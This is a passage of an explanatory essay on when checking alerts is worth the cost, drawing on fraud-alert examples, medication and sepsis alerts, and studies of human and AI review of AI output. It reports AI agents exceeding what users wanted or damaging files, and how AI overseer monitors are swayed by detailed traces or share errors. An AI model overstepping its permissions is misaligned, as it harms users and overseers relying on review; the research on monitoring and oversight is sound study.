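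- The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval cost them little. A developer whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.
- Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't state whether it chose the timing at random.
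- The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who reads the request knows what they agreed to.

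Even with generous allowance for these problems, 13.6% is very low for commands that a professional should recognise as dangerous. The test is good evidence that most testers weren't reading the requests, but much weaker evidence of how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

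Approval rates also don't count people who turn permission requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all of these requests.

### Why a permission request is a weak alert

A strong alert is much more likely to appear when something is wrong than when nothing is. Claude Code's manual mode requests approval for routine commands as well as dangerous ones, so a request hardly changes the odds that an action is harmful. If one in 1,000 of the actions sent for approval were harmful, the predictive value of a request would be about 0.001. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 83% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones. At the same base rate, the predictive value of a block would be about 0.17.

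The request can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31 of the 105, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. To check it properly, the user has to read the script, which raises the cost of checking, c.

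Suppose a check takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, worth 0.50, and the alert has a predictive value of 0.001. The check is worth doing only if a harmful action would cost more than 500. Skipping it is reasonable when the command runs in a folder of disposable test files, but a serious mistake when the command can reach a company's customer database.

Developers say they make this distinction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. But 34% had become less careful over time, and 21% approved by default. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% detection rate unless Anthropic's testers were unusually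 careless or people overestimate their own care.

People can do better when requests are clearer and bad ones are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant, all described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked about 60% of those seven, and they took an average of eight seconds per decision. They met a problem every few decisions, as in the laboratory studies of alarms, so the result may not carry over to work where problems are rare.

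Some of their approvals probably weren't lapses. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many may have been happy with the phone call. A planted case is a fair test only if the person would clearly reject it after reading it.

Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, where a skipped check does the most harm.

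### Medication alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have studied ignored alerts for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and a doctor who overrides a warning leaves the prescription unchanged. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Where clinicians later reviewed the cases, they judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

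Doctors can override most alerts and still make good decisions. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. The intensive care doctors made about 10 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, while the outpatient doctors made about 55, despite overriding a smaller share of alerts.

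However, a doctor may have overridden an alert by reflex even when the override was appropriate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, using patients' full records. Only 28 alerts were clinically relevant. The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but ignoring every alert would have been right for the 354 irrelevant ones, or 92.7% of the total.

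The relevant alerts are more informative. Doctors still overrode 15 of those 28 (54%), but they overrode 96% of the irrelevant ones, so they were distinguishing between the two to some extent. These figures cover 20 types of alert that the researchers chose because doctors often overrode them, so they don't describe the whole system. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less well on which responses were appropriate.

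Park and colleagues also found a serious problem with the hospital's logs. The software had recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as followed, but in about 155 of those cases the doctor had removed the prescription and then ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. An earlier study of the same hospital, using logs alone, had reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in the new sample.

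A hospital without reviewers can still look at whether overrides vary with the risk. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 30% of alerts for the patients who process the drugs worst and 39% for those with a milder impairment. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% otherwise. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. These results look more like judgement than a growing habit of overriding alerts, although having taken a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe.

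The way the software presents an alert can produce a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that 96.9% of mandatory alerts at one hospital led to an interception, compared with 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Staff may have judged the risks well, or they may have stopped only when the software made it hard to continue. Either way, the hospital should ask whether intercepting 517 prescriptions was worth sending 52,146 reminders.

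### AI warnings of sepsis

AI systems warn hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To judge whether staff are right to skip checking these warnings, a hospital needs to know their predictive value, the share that are correct. That share depends heavily on what the hospital counts as one alert.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. They used 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, during which staff couldn't see the scores. When they counted only one score per visit, 14.5% of the patients flagged had sepsis. When they assessed the alerts hour by hour, as staff would see them, only about 4% were true, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

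Other results vary widely. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the same Epic model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and also found a low predictive value and many alerts, with large differences between institutions. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists predictive values of about 27% for the TREWS system and 32% to 36% for an early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which uses a language model. The studies behind these figures may count alerts differently.

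A warning can be worth checking even if its predictive value is only 4%. A perfect check is worthwhile if it costs less than 4% of what a missed case costs, and a quick look at a patient who may have sepsis probably costs less than that. But if a nurse examined the patient an hour ago and the same warning returns with no new evidence, it is less likely to be true, and skipping the second check may be reasonable.

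Automatically silencing repeat alerts is risky. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, its ability to tell patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. A missed case would then look like a nurse's failure to respond, although the software had given no warning at the time.

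### When the alarm works and the response fails

In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and set off an alarm. According to Dillon, Burns and John (2018), in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems*, security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the uranium store heard the intruders hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work.

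The low predictive value of the alarms explains the officers' response but doesn't justify it. Suppose there were 300 false alarms a month and one real intrusion every ten years, so that about one alarm in 36,000 was real. If sending someone to look cost 50, each check would be worthwhile as long as an undetected intrusion cost more than 1.8 million. An undetected intrusion into a building full of weapons-grade uranium would almost certainly cost more than that.

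Dillon and colleagues drew a general lesson from a risk analysis of airport passenger screening for the US government. Screeners find a weapon only if a detector gives an alarm and the search that follows finds the weapon, so

share of weapons found = alarm's hit rate × share of flagged weapons that the search finds

If the detector flags 90% of weapons and the search finds half of those flagged, screeners find 45% of weapons. Adding a second detector that flags 99% raises this only to about 50%, while keeping the first detector and improving the search to 80% raises it to 72%. These figures are illustrative because the real ones are secret. The bank's system also flags 90% of frauds. If its analysts catch only half of the frauds flagged, improving the system alone can't raise the share caught above 50%.

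People sometimes disable an alarm instead of ignoring it. Dillon and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the gas alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew. They also describe a heart patient who died at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010. Ten nurses couldn't recall hearing the warning beeps during the last 20 minutes, and someone had switched off a separate bedside alarm the night before. An audit of skipped checks should therefore cover the alarm's settings too, because a disabled alarm leaves no ignored alerts in the log.

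### Telling justified skipping, overload and habit apart

The right remedy depends on why staff skip the checks. If the checks weren't worth making, the organisation should stop asking for them. If staff are overloaded, they need fewer alerts or more time, but those changes may not help someone who approves by habit. The following procedure distinguishes these three causes.

1. Check a random sample of alerts thoroughly, including ones that nobody opened, and estimate p for each type. Compare it with the checking range, using a value of c that includes what else staff could do with the time. Skipping alerts outside the range is justified, even if staff skip all of them.
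2. For alerts inside the range, plant cases of varied difficulty. Record whether each person caught the case and whether they opened the evidence that would have exposed it.
3. Separate skipped checks from failed ones. If people opened the right evidence and still missed the problem, they need training or clearer evidence, and more checks of the same kind won't help much.
4. If people didn't open the evidence, give some of them, chosen at random, a lighter load for a few weeks. Overload is the likely cause if they then catch many more planted cases.
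5. If detection stays low, compare cases with different stakes. People who approve by habit will tend to miss an expensive problem about as often as a cheap one, and to decide faster than anyone could read the evidence.

Random assignment matters in the fourth step because busy and quiet periods differ in other ways. A review of hospital alert systems, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. Overload could explain this difference, but the nurses who received more alerts may also have worked on different wards or received worse alerts.

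Overload can also make skipping checks a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also miss true ones. Reducing the load may then take a while to have any effect. The effect of a reminder may also fade. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, which is too few to estimate how fast attention fades, but the result is a reason to repeat the test after a few weeks.

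Skipping caused by poor incentives can also look like habit, because someone who bears little of the loss from a mistake may skip valuable checks even on a quiet day. If the organisation starts counting checking time towards people's targets, someone who was skipping deliberately should check more, while someone acting from habit may not change.

Suppose the bank's analysts are releasing many payments scored 2% and 8% without opening the customer's history. If a check costs 18, including the analyst's time, skipping it loses the bank nothing on a 2% payment but an average of 54 on an 8% payment.

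The bank plants 40 frauds among the 8% payments, 20 for analysts with their usual load and 20 for analysts with half as many alerts. If the first group catches 6 and the second catches 17, the analysts need more time. If the second group catches only 7, extra staff probably won't solve the problem, and the bank should look at habit and incentives. If there are only two analysts, the bank should swap their loads halfway through, since one may be better at spotting fraud.

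## Making checks cheaper, or doing without them

An organisation whose staff skip worthwhile checks can make each check cheaper or more accurate, reduce the harm a mistake does, or stop asking for checks. The best choice depends partly on how much a check already costs.

### Which change saves most

The imperfect check confirms 90% of frauds and clears 95% of genuine payments. If it costs 9, using it on the bank's alert with a p of 0.154 costs about 27 on average: 9 for the check itself, 14 for the frauds it wrongly clears and 4 for the genuine payments it wrongly confirms as fraud.

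The table shows how much three improvements would save per alert, if the bank chooses the cheapest response before and after each one.

| Improvement | c = 9 | c = 45 | c = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the checking cost | 4.50 | 22.50 | 21.50 |
| Halve F, from 100 to 50 | 2.10 | 20.80 | 42.30 |
| Raise the check's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.95 | 6.90 | 6.90 | 0 |

**When a check costs 9, better sensitivity saves the most**, because missed frauds are the largest part of the cost. Over 5,850 alerts, it saves 40,500, compared with about 26,300 for halving the cost of a check. Halving that cost is the best of the three options when a check costs between about 14 and 48. Above that, the bank should reduce F, because it can block payments without checking them if mistaken blocks are cheaper. At 90, the bank isn't checking alerts, so a more sensitive check saves nothing.

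The order also depends on p. For the alert with a p of 0.051, halving a checking cost of 9 still saves 4.50, but better sensitivity saves only 2.30, because there are fewer frauds to miss.

### Evidence attached to the alert

The bank could show an analyst the customer's recent payments next to each alert, or have the AI explain why it raised the alert. Both are meant to reduce c, but an explanation does so only if it is easier to check than the payment itself.

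*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI answers, when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. The paper uses this argument to account for earlier experiments in which explanations didn't prevent overreliance, since reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

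They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder mazes, explanations reduced it, and those that were easier to follow reduced it more. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance, as the checking range predicts when mistakes cost more.

Most AI answers are harder to verify than a route through a maze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

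| What came with the answer | People agreed when the AI was right | People agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers that came without explanations or sources because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

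People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). One such explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three explanations had this flaw, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

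An organisation may still do better to keep explanations. On Kim and colleagues' figures, people using an AI that was right 90% of the time would be right about 74% of the time with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

### When a quicker check catches less

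An aid can reduce c but also make the check less sensitive. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation. The last column below is calculated from the groups' overall accuracy and acceptance rates.

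| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | About 41% |

The explanation saved the most time, but people who used it missed most of the errors. If a similar tool halved the bank's checking cost to 4.50 and cut sensitivity in the same proportion, from 0.9 to 0.5, the average cost per alert would rise from 27 to about 78. The retrieved paragraphs are a better model for the bank. They saved nearly 13 seconds per judgement without reducing error detection, although people rejected more right answers.

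The explanations in this study were unusually one-sided because the researchers told the AI to justify each answer, though they told participants that a different AI would check it. An AI told to look for errors might have helped more. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people were also more accurate with the full article than with the explanation, so a short aid may leave out something people need to check the answer.

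Even people who are good at a task may gain nothing from seeing an AI's justification. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged AI answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

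Zhu and colleagues also used AI raters to compare a wider range of models. The most accurate models tended to give justifications that made errors harder to spot. Adding new information helped, such as an outside fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same maths problem. Rewording the justifications or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence didn't help. For a fraud alert, that suggests adding information the analyst doesn't already have, such as whether the customer has used the merchant before, rather than explaining the score more fluently.

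### People who never open the evidence

Placing evidence beside the alert avoids the effort of following a link. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people could reveal two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less often when they also had an explanation, but still relied on it when the explanation seemed flawed. The experiment didn't compare this layout with outside links, so it can't show how much the easier access contributed.

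Some people don't check even when it is easy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions, a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 consulted none for any question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. The chatbot's own links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited.

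A small reduction in c can therefore only affect the people in between. The others need a different remedy, such as a change in incentives or an automatic response. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Information about where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, though they found few studies of it. In the bank's terms, a general warning lowers a person's estimate of p for every alert, while a specific one helps them tell high-p alerts from low-p ones.

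### A second AI as the checker

An AI can check an alert for much less than an analyst's wages. This can greatly reduce c, so the AI's errors then matter more than its price. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models as "overseers" of another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the overseer always had a customer review that revealed any broken requirement.

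The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the first AI claimed to have taken. Some recommendations came with no trace or a brief one, while others came with a trace that went through every requirement and declared it checked. Overseers rejected more recommendations when the trace was detailed, although a confident trace might be expected to make them careless. Misses fell from 1.4% with no trace to 0% with a detailed one, while false alarms, meaning rejections of correct recommendations, rose from 39% to 60%. The overseers' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones barely changed.

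Suppose half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The detailed trace prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than about 15 times as much as a false alarm. At the invented bank, a miss costs nine times as much, so the trace would do more harm than good.

The break-even of 15 also assumes that half of the recommendations are wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, the same error rates would give a break-even of 135. The size of the fall in misses is also uncertain, because the 1.4% rate is based on only about four missed errors in 285 judgements.

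The models also differed widely around this average. False alarms rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one for a Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude models. All five models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026. An organisation should therefore test its own overseer on work it knows to be correct. The Qwen model's stated confidence wouldn't have exposed the problem, since it was almost the same when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it correctly accepted one.

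In the tests above, the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described. Adding that label was easy and prevented many false alarms. It reduced the Qwen model's false alarms with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%, and another model's from 58% to 30%. False alarms still rose with more detailed traces in three of the five models, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising the trace for models like these. Their results don't cover errors that can't be detected from the available evidence, which a persuasive trace might still hide.

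### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Adding another checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the calculation for two AIs that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

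e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two checkers miss 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker checker also misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both, and the weaker checker adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both.

The correlation between two checks' errors can determine whether the bank should pay for the second check. Suppose the second check also costs 9, has the same error rates as the first, and covers every payment the first one clears. It gains the bank about 1 per alert if the errors are independent, but loses about 2 if their correlation is 0.36, because it then catches far fewer of the frauds the first check missed.

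Correlations of that size are common among AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

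A panel of AI judges can still be useful when the judges are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 AI judges of product data was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed each of its members. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from another model family made little difference to shared errors. They studied 15 models, using simple classifiers to read their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate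 checker can be a better choice than a less similar one.

More accurate models may also be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

A bank can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Using Gorbett and colleagues' method, it could ask two AI models separately whether "this payment is fraudulent" and "this payment is genuine" are true. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The test misses consistent shared errors, such as when both models accept that a fraudulent payment is genuine and reject that it is fraudulent. To catch those, the bank needs outside information, such as from a call to the customer.

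### First steps that can be undone

A bank can often hold a payment instead of blocking it. This lowers F, because a genuine customer loses some time rather than the purchase. Suppose the bank holds every flagged payment and asks the customer by message to confirm it. If the wait costs a genuine customer 10, accepting an alert with a p of 0.154 costs about 8.50 on average. Even a perfect check costs 9, so it isn't worth having an analyst check the alert.

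The customer now makes the check, but a thief who controls the customer's phone can confirm the payment. If thieves did this for one in twenty of the fraudulent payments held, the average cost would rise to about 15, still well below the 27 for the analyst's imperfect check.

With F at 10, the break-even probability falls from 10% to about 1.1%, so the bank should also hold many payments that it would otherwise ignore. Frequent holds can raise F, though, because a customer who has to wait every week may change banks. A hold also becomes a block if the message reaches a customer who is asleep or abroad, or if the seller cancels the order after an hour. Before it relies on a low F, the bank should measure how many genuine payments go through after a hold.

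The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A block by Claude Code's classifier doesn't have to end the task, so a false alert does less harm.

### When to automate, require compliance or stay silent

Above the upper limit of the checking range, the best response is always to act, so the organisation can automate the response instead of leaving the choice to a person. If the imperfect check costs 9 and the bank can make only one check, that limit is about 46.5%, so the bank's system should block payments scored 50% or 95%.

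Automation fails when p is high on average but low in cases that a person would recognise. At the Israeli dairy, an alarm connected directly to the cleaning system could flush a tank that someone had just filled. The factory could avoid this by having the system first look up when the tank was filled, which is still a check but takes almost no effort.

Sometimes a person has to carry out the action, as when a pilot responds to a collision warning. The organisation should then **require compliance** if p is above the upper limit, or if delay has eliminated the checking range and p is above the break-even probability. An order to comply changes only what people do, not the costs, so it fails when they disobey, as many flight crews do. It also does harm if p is too low. Making staff block every flagged payment when p is 0.051 would cost the bank about 95 per alert, compared with 46 for ignoring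 the alerts.

People who follow such an order need protection from blame when the alert is false, or they will have a personal reason to check anyway. The order should also allow an exception when complying would clearly be dangerous, as the UK's rule for pilots does.

Below the lower limit, the best response is always to ignore the alert. The organisation should switch it off, because even an ignored alert takes some attention. At a base rate of 0.3%, dismissing the bank's 5,255 alerts at 10 seconds each would take more than 14 hours.

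A low p alone doesn't justify silencing alerts, because the lower limit also depends on M, which was enormous at the Y-12 nuclear site. A low average p isn't enough either, because some of the alerts may have high scores. If checks are too expensive, the bank should silence only the low-scoring alerts and keep blocking the high-scoring payments.

After the bank switches an alert off, it should keep recording the cases that would have triggered the alert and include some of them in its random checks.
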